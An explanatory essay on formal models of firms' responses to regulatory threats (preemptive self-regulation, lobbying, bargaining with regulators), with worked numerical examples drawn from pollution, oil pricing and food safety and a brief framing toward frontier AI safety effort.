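# Self-Regulate or Lobby: Formal Models of How Firms Respond to Regulatory Threats, and How They Fit Frontier AI

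## Regulatory threats and the ways a firm can respond

Self-regulation is costly restraint that a firm or an industry adopts before any law requires it. A chemical company that cuts its toxic emissions below the legal limit is self-regulating, and so is a bank that tightens its controls on the sale of risky securities. Since about 1990, economists and political scientists have studied self-regulation as a response to regulatory threats, meaning the prospect that a government will impose new or tougher rules on an industry. Most of their formal models use the example of pollution, where the restraint is abatement. For the companies that build the most capable AI systems, it would be safety work. The term "voluntary effort", written V in the equations, covers both.

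A firm that expects a new law can restrain itself in advance, hoping that the law's supporters will lose interest. It can wait and comply if the law passes. It can lobby against the law. Or it can both restrain itself and lobby, which may cost less than doing either alone, even though it seems inconsistent to pay to fix a problem and also pay to prevent a law against it.

Businesspeople have described the first option openly. *Preempting future regulations* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) quotes the technical director of the American home-appliance makers' association, who said in the 1970s that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." It also cites six large Wall Street firms that agreed in 1995 to tighten their controls on derivatives trading to try to head off legal restrictions.

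### Why a firm would pay for something no law requires

On the face of it this is odd behaviour for a business that wants to maximise profit. One explanation is that the restraint isn't really a cost: cleaner production wastes less material, or customers pay extra for green products. That does happen. The economist Thomas Lyon, in *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts*, an article for the Cato Institute (2003), describes a project in which Dow Chemical and an environmental group cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 percent and saved $5.6 million a year. But the group then invited 65 other firms to try something similar, and every one of them declined. Lyon concludes that savings and green customers play a modest part, and that the chance to influence regulation is what makes most corporate environmentalism pay. (That is a judgement from cases, and the 65 refusals could have other causes,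 such as distrust of the environmental group.)

The models mostly avoid this argument through their definition of zero effort. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) defines it as the point at which the firm has already taken every step that pays for itself. Any further effort is a pure loss, so only politics can explain it.

The political explanation is that the firm accepts a small cost to avoid a bigger one. A mandatory rule might demand more than the voluntary programme, and it might prescribe a particular technology when the firm could have found a cheaper one. Fighting over the rule also costs money, whoever wins. If a moderate voluntary effort persuades the rule's supporters that a campaign is no longer worthwhile, the firm is better off. Economists call this preemption.

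Some firms do not want to preempt regulation. DuPont, the leading producer of the refrigerants known as CFCs, volunteered in 1988 to stop making them, and according to Lyon this encouraged governments to tighten the rules for everybody. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes, so a ban hurt its rivals more than it hurt DuPont. Most of the models omit such firms and assume that the industry would prefer no rule at all.

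### Four things that make a threat strong

When people call a regulatory threat "strong", they can be referring to at least four different quantities. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, say the prevailing view among economists and policymakers is that voluntary programmes work only with a strong threat behind them. They quote a 2002 survey in which Alberini and Segerson call for "a strong and credible regulatory threat".

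The passage probability, ρ, is the chance that a rule becomes law once someone has formally proposed it. In October 1975 the US Senate voted 54 to 45 against an amendment to break up the large oil companies by barring big producers of crude oil from refining, transporting or selling it. The narrow margin surprised the industry, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Lobbying by Public Relations Big Oil at Bay* (1976). An oil executive who had thought the chance of a break-up was close to zero had good reason to raise that estimate after the vote, even though the proposal was no harsher than before.

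The strictness of a rule, written M for mandate, is the level of effort it would require. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, called for a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 1999. In 1990 governments amended it to require a complete phase-out by 2000, which doubled the required cut and extended the deadline by only a year.

The organising cost, k, is the staff, money and time that supporters of regulation must spend to get a rule proposed. These supporters might be consumers, environmentalists or AI safety campaigners, but the models usually treat them as one advocacy group. A disaster can quickly lower k, because campaigners have much less persuading to do when the public already distrusts an industry. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association surveyed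 the public and found that people trusted chemical firms about as much as tobacco and nuclear power companies. The association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental commitments that every member had to accept.

Finally, the blocking cost, B, is what the industry must spend on lobbying to cut the passage probability by a given amount. Early in 1993 the Clinton administration floated several proposals to tax energy. Opposition came quickly, and by June the administration had given up. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. Since opponents needed only months to stop the tax, blocking it was probably cheap compared with what it would have cost them.

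These quantities need not move together, since a mild bill can be likely to pass and a harsh one easy to defeat. Some of them also depend on each other, and models differ on how. Fleckinger and Glachant survey the approaches. Segerson and Miceli (1998) treat the probability of passage as fixed, while Lyon and Maxwell (2003) let it fall as the proposed rule gets stricter, reasoning that a harsher bill provokes more opposition. Other models let lobbyists raise or lower it. In Fleckinger and Glachant's own model, the regulator can raise it by working harder on the case for the law.

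The models disagree partly because a "stronger" threat means a higher ρ in one model and a higher M or lower k in another, and there is no reason to expect these changes to have the same effect. But some of the disagreement remains even when the models vary the same quantity.

### Expected cost

The models compare a certain cost today with the expected cost of waiting, which is the size of the possible later cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bill that is about to be introduced would cost a firm $100 million if passed, and has a 30 percent chance of passing. The expected cost of waiting is then $30 million, so the firm should pay for a $20 million voluntary programme if the programme would certainly keep the bill from being introduced. If the bill had only a 15 percent chance of passing, the expected cost of waiting would be $15 million, and the firm should wait.

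If the chance of passage is again 30 percent, but the firm can halve it by spending $10 million on lobbying, the total expected cost of lobbying is $25 million, including $15 million from the rule itself. The voluntary programme is still cheaper. If the same lobbying costs $3 million, the total drops to $18 million and the firm should lobby. The two cases differ only in the cost of lobbying, with the rule's strictness and initial chance of passing unchanged.

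(This example cheats a little, because it holds the price of the voluntary programme fixed at $20 million. In the actual models that price moves too, since advocates who expect to win will want more before they agree to stay home. A lot of the later argument turns on how fast it moves.)

Modellers usually assume that each extra unit of effort costs a firm more than the last. Lyon and Maxwell use the simplest version, in which cost is the square of effort. Five units of effort then cost 25, while a coin toss between 0 and 10 units costs 50 on average, though the average effort is the same. Firms in these models therefore have a reason to prefer a moderate obligation for certain to a gamble on a severe one.

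### Reasoning from the last move backwards

The other tool comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. When the parties move in turn, we can work out what they will do by starting with the last move and reasoning back to the first.

In Lyon and Maxwell's version, the industry first chooses its voluntary effort. The advocacy group sees that effort and decides whether to spend k on a campaign. If it does, a proposal goes forward and passes with a known probability ρ. The model is solved backwards from the vote. The group compares k with ρ multiplied by what winning would add, which is the gap between the mandate and what firms already do. The industry can anticipate this comparison. Each unit of voluntary effort narrows the gap, so the industry can calculate how much effort would keep the group from campaigning and decide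 whether that much is worthwhile.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the industry knows, at least roughly, how much a campaign would cost the campaigners. The second is that the industry's effort is irreversible. Lyon and Maxwell treat it as a sunk investment, such as a scrubber already installed on a chimney. Campaigners would have much less reason to back down in exchange for a promise that the firm could later drop.

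### Regulation as the product of competing pressure groups

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) provides the underlying theory of where laws come from. It argues that the state is "a potential resource or threat to every industry" and that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. In this theory, small groups with a lot at stake per member win because informing themselves and organising would take scattered consumers too much time and money.

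Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned this into a formal model in which politicians seek the largest majority they can get. They trade off one group's support against another's opposition, so no single interest gets everything it wants. Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modelled policy as the balance between groups that each spend resources on pressure. In his model, the more a subsidy or tax wastes, the less pressure its beneficiaries apply and the more the people paying for it push back.

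Peltzman later softened Stigler's claim but kept part of it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts the point that even a rule with real benefits can protect big firms. For example, proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and a large established company can bear the expense far more easily than a small innovator.

This theory is useful to a threatened firm because it gives causes for ρ, k and B. It also suggests how large each is likely to be by default. A few large companies with much to lose from a rule should find it fairly easy to organise against it, while the many people who would each benefit slightly should find it hard to organise in support. Bhopal shows that this pattern does not always hold.

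### From oil prices to pollution

The first work on self-regulation under threat was about prices. During the 1979 oil crisis, the US government did not control the prices of some fuels, but might have done so if voters got angry enough. Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, compared the prices that major domestic oil companies charged for these fuels with those of less visible firms, and measured political pressure by the amount of television coverage of the energy crisis. Coverage affected the relative price of home heating oil but not that of residual fuel oil, the heavy grade that power stations and ships burn, as one would expect if the companies were restraining prices where voters would notice.

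A companion study, *Regulation via Threats* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1990), supports this. It found that large, visible firms restrained their diesel prices when the oil industry received heavy television coverage, and did so less when the government was busy with other issues. A busy government has much the same effect as a high organising cost. The firms also showed less restraint when trouble in the Middle East gave them an excuse for higher prices. These are correlations from a single crisis, and television coverage is a rough proxy for a threat, but the pattern across products and circumstances is hard to explain by fuel costs alone.

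*Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat* (Glazer and McMillan, 1992) provides a theory of how the threat of regulation affects a monopolist's price. As Saglam (2018) explains it in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, the monopolist sets its price while a number of legislators watch, any of whom can introduce a bill to regulate it. Drafting and promoting a bill takes time and effort, which each legislator weighs against the benefit of regulation. A lower price reduces that benefit and so makes a bill less likely. The monopolist therefore always charges less than it would without the threat. Oddly, at a given price, adding legislators makes regulation less likely, because each has more colleagues to leave the work to.

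Much of the later literature applies this structure to other subjects. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, did much to establish a version about pollution rather than price, in which environmental groups, instead of legislators, must decide whether a campaign is worth running. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, applied the structure to the information that companies give investors, and found that firms in their model mostly disclose just enough to deter a stricter rule.

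Four views have come out of this work about what firms do when the threat grows:

- A stronger threat brings more voluntary effort, because firms have to offer more to keep the advocates from campaigning.
- A strong threat can end voluntary effort, because buying off advocates who expect to win may cost more than doing nothing and taking a chance on the vote.
- Firms lobby when a law is cheap to block, and then have little reason to restrain themselves.
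- Self-regulation and lobbying work together, because early effort leaves the supporters of a law with less to gain from it and so weakens the push that lobbyists have to resist.

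## The view that a stronger threat brings more voluntary effort

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites work from 1999 to 2016 that favours backing voluntary programmes with a strong threat. The reasoning starts from the expected-cost comparison, which implies that a firm will pay more to remove the threat when a law is more likely to pass.

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models this as a negotiation between a regulator and a firm over the level of voluntary effort. If they agree, the regulator drops the matter in exchange for the firm's effort. If they don't, the regulator seeks legislation, which passes with a fixed probability ρ.

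### What each side will accept

Let C(V) be what effort V costs the firm, and let W(V) be what the same effort is worth to society after subtracting the firm's cost. Both are zero when the firm does nothing. Fleckinger and Glachant write out the acceptance conditions for a more elaborate game. With a fixed ρ and no effort before the talks begin, their conditions reduce to these:

Firm: C(V) ≤ ρ × C(M)

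Regulator: W(V) ≥ ρ × W(M)

The firm signs if the agreement costs it no more than the expected cost of the law, and the regulator signs if the agreement is worth at least as much as the expected value of the law.

Suppose that V units of effort cost the firm V² and give everyone else benefits of 20V, so that total welfare is W(V) = 20V − V². Welfare peaks at 10 units, so a public-spirited regulator would propose a mandate of 10 units, which would cost the firm 100. If the probability that the mandate becomes law, ρ, is 0.36, its expected cost to the firm is 36, and the firm will accept any agreement up to 6 units. For the regulator, the mandate would be worth 100 if it passed, so its expected value is 36, the same as the value of 2 units of certain effort. Any agreement between 2 and 6 units therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as with no deal.

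| Passage probability ρ | Least the regulator accepts | Agreement with equal bargaining power | Most the firm accepts | Average effort with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.36 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.64 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.90 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The middle column uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) applies the same rule to a related model.

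Every column rises with ρ, as this view holds. In the working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) reported that a higher probability of legislation generally raises the level of abatement in the agreement.

They also found that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. Fleckinger and Glachant's proof of the equivalent result shows why. Suppose the two sides agree on the average effort that the law would produce, which is 3.6 units when ρ is 0.36. The firm's cost is then about 13 instead of an expected 36, because its costs climb steeply with effort. The regulator gets about 59 instead of an expected 36, because the early units of effort are worth the most. Both sides therefore prefer the certain effort to the gamble on the law. The room for a deal disappears only when the law is certain, and then the firm does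 what the law would have required.

### Bargaining power can matter as much as the threat

In the table, a weaker threat can bring more effort when bargaining power differs. A firm with all the bargaining power can hold the regulator to the least it will accept, which is 4 units at ρ = 0.64. A regulator with all the bargaining power gets 6 units at ρ = 0.36, a much weaker threat. So it's only safe to conclude that a rise in ρ will raise effort if bargaining power stays the same. Someone who compares two industries or countries by the probability of legislation alone could easily be wrong about which has more voluntary effort.

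It also makes a difference which part of the threat gets stronger. Keep ρ at 0.36 but suppose that the legislature, perhaps after a scandal, would impose a mandate of 15 units instead of 10. The firm is now frightened enough to accept 9 units. But the regulator thinks 15 units is excessive, values the law at 75 instead of 100, and would settle for about 1.5 units to avoid it. The range of possible agreements has widened in both directions, from 2–6 to 1.5–9. A harsher mandate therefore gets more out of the firm if the regulator is a strong bargainer, and may get less if the regulator is weak. (A higher ρ has no such ambiguity, since it moves both ends of the range up.)

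Segerson and Miceli found that an agreement can reach the socially best level, 10 units in this example, if legislation is probable enough, though this isn't guaranteed. One way this can happen is if volunteering gives the firm more flexibility than the law would. Suppose a firm that volunteers can choose its own methods and reach 10 units at a cost of 100, while a law that prescribes the methods would cost it 125. The firm will then accept 10 units once ρ reaches 0.8. But the regulator, knowing that the law is wasteful, would also settle for less than before, about 3.7 units. Bargaining power again decides where between 3.7 and 10 units they agree.

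Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, takes the bargaining out. A food company decides whether to adopt a safety system before the government requires one, and the voluntary system has to match the mandatory one, so the company can't fob the government off with half of it. It volunteers if

π(voluntary) ≥ ρ × π(mandatory) + (1 − ρ) × π(nothing)

where each π is the company's expected payoff, including sales, goodwill, costs and losses from contaminated food. Volunteering should never pay less than complying with a mandate, because it earns more goodwill and leaves the company free to find the cheapest method. It follows that a company facing a certain mandate always volunteers.

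If volunteering costs the company a net 20 and a mandate would cost 25, it volunteers once ρ reaches 0.8. Now suppose safer food also cuts its expected losses from lawsuits and lost customers by 10, whether it adopts the system voluntarily or under a mandate. The two net costs drop to 10 and 15, and the threshold falls to about 0.67. A weaker threat can therefore be enough when courts and customers already give the company some reason to adopt the system. As the threat grows in this version, effort jumps from nothing to the full amount at the threshold and never falls.

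All these results assume that the firm has no influence over the legislature. Glachant's model allows the firm to lobby, which can weaken the law but not block it. This strengthens the case for a deal, at least where someone can enforce it. Suppose lobbying would reduce the mandate to 6 units, which would cost the firm 36, and the lobbying itself would cost 13. To avoid this total cost of 49, the firm would volunteer up to 7 units, which would also cost 49, even though the law would have required only 6.

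### When campaigners must decide whether to fight

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which circulated as a working paper in 1998, also centres on the costs of fighting. Its model has no regulator to bargain with. The government only turns political pressure into rules, and consumers, who play the part of the advocacy group, must organise and campaign for any rule they want. The model also has no ρ, because the contest between the two sides directly determines how strict the mandate is. A stronger threat here mainly means a lower organising cost k.

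The game has three stages. Firms choose their voluntary effort V. Consumers then decide whether to start a campaign, and if they do, both sides spend money to influence the mandate M. Finally, firms produce and sell their goods with total effort Z = V + M. The solution again starts from the last stage.

**Output.** The firms sell identical products and each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' production as given (economists call this Cournot competition). A firm that produces q units earns

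[P(Q) − c(Z)] × q − F(Z)

where P(Q) is the market price when the industry as a whole produces Q, c(Z) is the cost of each unit and F(Z) is the cost of equipment. Both costs rise with effort at an increasing rate. The upshot for the earlier stages is that profit, π(Z), falls as total effort goes up, and each further unit hurts more than the last. The model gives firms no green customers to win, since consumers see only the state of the air or water and can't tell which company dirtied it. It also assumes that voluntary and mandatory effort cost the same, which removes the advantage of flexibility and leaves only politics to make firms volunteer.

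**The influence contest.** To take part, consumers must first pay the organising cost. The model follows Stigler in making organising easier for a few firms than for scattered consumers, and sets the firms' own cost at zero. Consumers then spend an amount a on pressure and firms spend an amount l. The mandate rises with a and falls with l, with diminishing returns to both. Each participant stops spending when the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar's worth of benefit:

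Consumers: U_Z × M_a = 1

Firms: π_Z × M_l = 1

U is a consumer's wellbeing, and subscripts mark rates of change. For example, M_a is how much the mandate increases with one more dollar of consumer pressure. Consumers dislike pollution but also dislike high prices, so U_Z falls as effort increases and eventually turns negative.

When one side spends more, the other responds by spending more too. If consumers lobby harder, the mandate gets stricter. Each additional unit of required effort would then hurt firms more, so they also lobby harder. This is why both sides can spend a lot even when the resulting rule is moderate.

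Firms choose their level of voluntary effort knowing how the contest would go. This effort is binding, as in Lyon and Maxwell's version. For example, a firm might sell an environmental group the legal right to dictate how the firm logs a forest.

Binding effort changes both sides' incentives in the contest. Consumers who already have some of what they want gain less from each further unit, so they spend less at any given level of opposition. In game theory terms, effort makes them "soft". It makes firms "tough" because each further unit costs them more than the last. If Z units of effort cost Z², the first unit costs a firm 1 and the sixth costs it 11, so a firm that has already done five units will fight harder against another unit than a firm that has done none.

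Facing a softer opponent and mounting a tougher defence, firms get a weaker mandate. But under a condition that comes up again in the welfare results, each unit of voluntary effort cuts the mandate by less than one unit, so total effort rises. Firms also spend more on lobbying. Voluntary effort that fails to prevent the consumers' campaign therefore leaves firms worse off than if they had done nothing, so they should either do enough to prevent it or make no voluntary effort.

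### Deterring an opponent by making it better off

A stripped-down example shows how this works. Treat consumers as one body, and suppose that they value total effort at 20Z − Z², this time leaving out the firms' costs. Winning M units of mandate takes M² of campaign spending. Effort costs the industry Z² as before, and whenever there's a campaign it spends 11 on lobbying. (Fixing that figure leaves out the "tough" response, which would make failed half-measures even more expensive for the industry.)

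If firms do nothing and consumers campaign, consumers do best by winning 5 units. These are worth 75 and cost 25 in campaign spending, for a gain of 50 before the organising cost, k. If firms have already done V units, campaigning gains consumers a further (10 − V)²/2 before that cost, so they don't campaign if this is no more than k.

| Voluntary effort V | Consumers' payoff if they stay out | Payoff if they campaign, before paying k | Gain from campaigning |
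|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 36 | 68 | 32 |
| 4 | 64 | 82 | 18 |
| 6 | 84 | 92 | 8 |

The third column shows that the firms' effort raises campaigning's payoff from 50 to 82 as V goes from 0 to 4. This is odd from the viewpoint of business competition economics. A company that wants to keep a rival out of its market normally makes entry less attractive, for example by building a factory so large that the newcomer would face a price war. Economists call an investment that raises a rival's payoff from entry a "fat cat" strategy, and it usually fails to deter entry.

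Voluntary effort works in this case because it raises consumers' payoff from not campaigning more than their payoff from campaigning. Going from 0 to 4 units raises the first by 64 and the second by 32, so consumers have less reason to campaign. They breathe the cleaner air even if they don't campaign, whereas a company that stays out of a market earns the same amount regardless of what the incumbent has built.

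### Both edges of Proposition 1

In the example, firms must volunteer effort V of at least 10 − √(2k) to keep consumers from campaigning. They compare the cost of that effort with the cost of a campaign, which is 36 (25 for the mandate and 11 for lobbying), so they will volunteer at most 6 units.

| Organising cost k | What happens | Voluntary effort | Final effort | Consumers' net payoff | Cost to firms |
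|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Consumers blockaded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | Preemption | 2 | 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 18 | Preemption | 4 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 8 | Preemption (just worthwhile) | 6 | 6 | 84 | 36 |
| 2 | Campaign and mandate | 0 | 5 | 48 | 36 |

Proposition 1 of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* generalises this pattern for an industry whose firms act together. (Firms that cannot coordinate preempt over a narrower range of organising costs.) When the organising cost k is above an upper limit, here 50, consumers are blockaded, meaning that a campaign would cost them more than it could win even against firms that had done nothing, so firms do nothing. Below that limit, voluntary effort rises steadily as k falls. The paper treats this rise as its main prediction and presents data on toxic chemical releases in support of it.

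There may also be a lower threshold for k, here 8. Below it, consumers can campaign so cheaply that only a very large voluntary effort would stop them. If k is 2, firms would have to volunteer 8 units at a cost of 64, so they prefer the fight, which costs them 36. Voluntary effort therefore drops abruptly from 6 units to zero as k falls below 8.

The lower edge doesn't always exist. Even consumers who can organise for free must spend money on the contest, and if it is expensive enough, firms can preempt them at any k. This tends to happen when consumers place a high and slowly declining value on further effort, or when effort quickly becomes very costly to firms, so that they would fight hard. In the example, raising the industry's lobbying bill from 11 to 75 would be enough to remove the edge, because firms would then be willing to volunteer all 10 units. According to the paper's numerical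 examples, either pattern can easily occur.

So a paper that people can fairly cite for the view that stronger threats bring more effort also contains an exception to it. Segerson and Miceli's model has no such exception because its firms negotiate an agreement that ends the threat. Effort that firms undertake on their own doesn't end it, because consumers can accept the cleaner air and campaign anyway. When k is 2, the contest nets consumers 48 and costs firms 36. Consumers would do better with a binding deal for 3 units, and so would firms, since it would cost them only 9. Both sides would prefer any binding deal from about 2.8 to 6 units to the contest. But if firms do 3 units without a deal, consumers will campaign for more. For the optimistic view to hold at very high levels of threat, then, whoever makes the threat must be able to commit to dropping it. A regulator might be able to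 do that, but a loose movement of campaigners probably can't, because any of them can start again next year.

Glachant raises a different challenge to the upper edge, arguing that the blockade depends on leaving out an active regulator. If firms did nothing because consumers found it too hard to organise, a regulator who cared about pollution could start the legislative process itself, and firms would again have a reason to volunteer. This seems right where an agency has the staff and authority to propose rules. In practice, the relevant k is that of whoever can most easily get a proposal started, which may be an agency, a single legislator or a campaign group. The blockade still holds where nobody in government is willing or able to act.

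### Whether the public is better off

Firms might cheat the public by doing a little voluntarily to head off a law that would make them do a lot. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* finds more in firms' favour than one might expect, but it judges voluntary effort against a rather poor alternative.

That alternative is the contest, and Proposition 3 shows that the contest produces too little regulation if there are more consumers than firms and the contest would produce at least some regulation. One reason is free-riding. Someone who gives $100 to a campaign pays the whole $100, while everybody gets the cleaner air, so each person gives less than the group would want. Firms also free-ride when they lobby, but less so because there are fewer of them. The other reason is diminishing returns. Consumers have to outspend firms to get any regulation at all, and each extra dollar buys the bigger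 spender less.

Voluntary effort can be further from the social optimum than the contest's outcome, or closer to it. In the numerical example, the contest produces 5 units, while preemption produces 4 when k is 18 and 6 when k is 8. When k is near the top of its range, firms can preempt the contest with almost no voluntary effort.

Yet Proposition 4 shows that when preemption happens, both sides are better off than if firms had done nothing and the contest had gone ahead, because neither side has to pay for the contest. At k = 18, consumers get 4 units instead of 5, but they save 25 in campaign spending and 18 in organising costs, so they end up with 64 instead of 32. Firms pay 16 instead of 36.

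Firms gain from preempting, since they wouldn't do it otherwise. Consumers gain too. They would do better campaigning after firms had volunteered some effort than campaigning against firms that had done nothing, because total effort would be higher and they would spend less to get it. Firms that preempt offer just enough to make consumers indifferent between that better campaign and not campaigning. Not campaigning must therefore also be better for consumers than a campaign against firms that had done nothing.

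This result depends on the earlier condition that neither side's spending much affects how productive the other side's spending is. If each dollar from industry made campaigners' dollars far less effective, the extra lobbying by "tough" firms could weaken the campaign so much that voluntary effort left consumers with a weaker threat than before. Consumers might then decide not to campaign because they could no longer win, and be worse off as a result. The paper doesn't argue that the condition usually holds, and follows Becker in saying that theory gives no reason to expect the interaction to go either way. The welfare result follows if the condition holds, but how often it holds is an empirical question.

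The effect of self-regulation on welfare also depends on what the government can do next. Fleckinger and Glachant study a firm that restrains itself before meeting a regulator who can decide how hard to push for a law. In the terms of the first example, a mandate of 10 units adds 100 to social welfare if the firm has done nothing, but only 64 if it has already done 2 units. The regulator then has less reason to push, so ρ falls and the firm gains a stronger negotiating position. In that case, self-regulation lowers welfare. If the regulator can legislate but not negotiate, self-regulation raises welfare, as in the consumers' contest. If the regulator can influence the strictness of the law but not its chance of passing, self-regulation doesn't change welfare.

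### How helping campaigners can backfire

If voluntary effort goes up as organising costs come down, many people would conclude that governments should help consumers organise. American states have done something similar by funding offices, with names such as "Division of Ratepayer Advocates", that represent consumers when utilities ask for higher prices.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* warns that subsidising consumers can backfire. A subsidy helps if it brings them out of the blockaded range. In the example, reducing k from 60 to 32 gets them 2 units of effort instead of none. Reducing k from 18 to 8 also helps, raising their payoff from 64 to 84. But a larger subsidy that reduces k from 18 to 2 makes firms give up on preemption. Consumers then have to pay for a campaign and get 5 units instead of 6, so their payoff falls to 48, below the 64 they had without a subsidy. Firms are also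 worse off, and taxpayers have paid for the subsidy.

This is because consumers who face high organising costs will predictably leave firms alone once firms have made a reasonable voluntary effort, so firms can safely make that effort. If organising costs are low, firms can no longer count on being left alone.

One remedy in the paper is to let firms coordinate their voluntary effort without fear of antitrust prosecution. Coordination lowers the threshold at which preemption stops being worthwhile, which leaves more room for subsidies to help before they do harm. But a government would still have to judge where that threshold is, which depends partly on how much the industry would spend on fighting regulation. Firms have little reason to report that honestly.

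## The view that a strong threat can end voluntary effort

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, voluntary effort can collapse when campaigning becomes very cheap. Lyon and Maxwell's *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* shows that it can also collapse when a law becomes more likely to pass. In a simple example of their model, an industry makes a modest voluntary effort when the probability of passage, ρ, is 15 percent, and none when it is 50 percent. At 90 percent, the industry makes more than double the effort it made at 15 percent.

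The paper seems to have remained a working paper, since Lyon's 2024 CV lists dozens of journal articles but not this one. The lack of journal publication matters less than it would for an empirical study, because anyone can check the main result with a calculator.

### Solving the game

The model has one industry, one advocacy group and one regulator. Effort of z units costs the industry z² and is worth z to the group. The regulator cares about both sides, so it wants the effort that makes z − z² as large as possible. That is 0.5 units, which becomes the mandate M. (The units are arbitrary. What matters is how other quantities compare with 0.5.)

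As before, the industry commits to V, and the group then decides whether to spend k on a campaign. If it does, the mandate passes with probability ρ. Effort already made counts towards the mandate, so the industry ends up at M if the law passes and stays at V if it fails.

A group that stays out gets V. A group that campaigns expects

ρM + (1 − ρ)V − k

which is the same as V + ρ(M − V) − k. It therefore stays out if ρ(M − V) is no more than k, or in other words if

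V ≥ M − k/ρ

The term k/ρ is what the group spends, on average, for each law it wins. If a campaign costs 0.05 and succeeds half the time, a win costs 0.10, and the group will settle for 0.10 less than the full mandate.

The industry compares two costs. Preempting costs (M − k/ρ)², while doing nothing leads to a campaign and an expected cost of ρM². So it preempts if

(M − k/ρ)² < ρM²

Here too, voluntary effort that is too small to stop the group from pushing for the law costs the industry more than doing nothing. If ρ is 0.5 and stopping the group takes 0.4 units of effort, an industry that does 0.3 units pays 0.17 on average (0.09 if the law fails and 0.25 if it passes). Doing nothing would cost it 0.125 on average.

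### Effort disappears in the middle and then returns

With M at 0.5 and k at 0.05, the choice looks like this:

| Passage probability ρ | Effort needed to preempt | Cost of preempting | Expected cost of doing nothing | Voluntary effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 (group blockaded) |
| 0.15 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.167 |
| 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.125 | 0 |
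| 0.70 | 0.429 | 0.184 | 0.175 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.444 |
| 1.00 | 0.450 | 0.203 | 0.250 | 0.450 |

Calculating three of these rows by hand shows that preemption costs the industry less than doing nothing at ρ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.9, but more at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.15, k/ρ is 0.333, so the group wants 0.5 − 0.333 = 0.167 units from the industry. Those units cost 0.167² = 0.028, while doing nothing costs 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.038. At ρ = 0.5, the group wants 0.4 units, which cost 0.16, while doing nothing costs 0.125. At ρ = 0.9, the group wants 0.444 units, which cost 0.198, while doing nothing costs 0.225.

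The group is blockaded when ρ is below 0.10. The industry preempts when ρ is between 0.10 and about 0.17, does nothing between about 0.17 and 0.75, and preempts again above that.

The gap appears because the cost of preempting and the cost of doing nothing both rise with ρ, but at different rates. As ρ rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the group's spending per win falls from 0.5 to 0.167, and the effort it will settle for jumps from zero to 0.333, two thirds of the mandate. Raising ρ from 0.30 to 1 increases that demand only to 0.45. The expected cost of doing nothing rises linearly, so the cost of preempting overtakes it early on, and then the cost of doing nothing slowly catches up.

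If the probability were one, the group would win 0.5 units but spend 0.05 to win them, so it would accept 0.45. The industry would then do slightly less than the law would require. The same is true for any positive k, so a probability close enough to one always restores voluntary effort in this model.

A binding deal would remove the gap, as it would in the contest between firms and consumers. At ρ = 0.5, a campaign against an idle industry is worth 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 to the group, and the industry would do up to 0.354 units to remove the threat, so both would accept a deal for 0.3 units. Without a deal, 0.3 units wouldn't stop the group from campaigning, because a campaign for the rest would be worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, twice its cost. A similar deal is possible at every value of ρ below one.

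### Expensive campaigns close the gap

Taking square roots in the preemption condition and rearranging gives

ρ(1 − √ρ) < k/M

The left side is small when ρ is near zero or near one. Its maximum is 4/27, at ρ = 4/9. If k is more than 4M/27, the condition therefore holds at every ρ, and the industry preempts whenever the group isn't blockaded. With a mandate of 0.5, the critical organising cost is about 0.074. Lyon and Maxwell show with a graph that the gap shrinks and then vanishes as k rises, and the critical cost given here follows from their condition.

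| Organising cost k | Group blockaded below ρ of | Industry does nothing, despite a likely campaign, when ρ is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 to 0.75 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | never |

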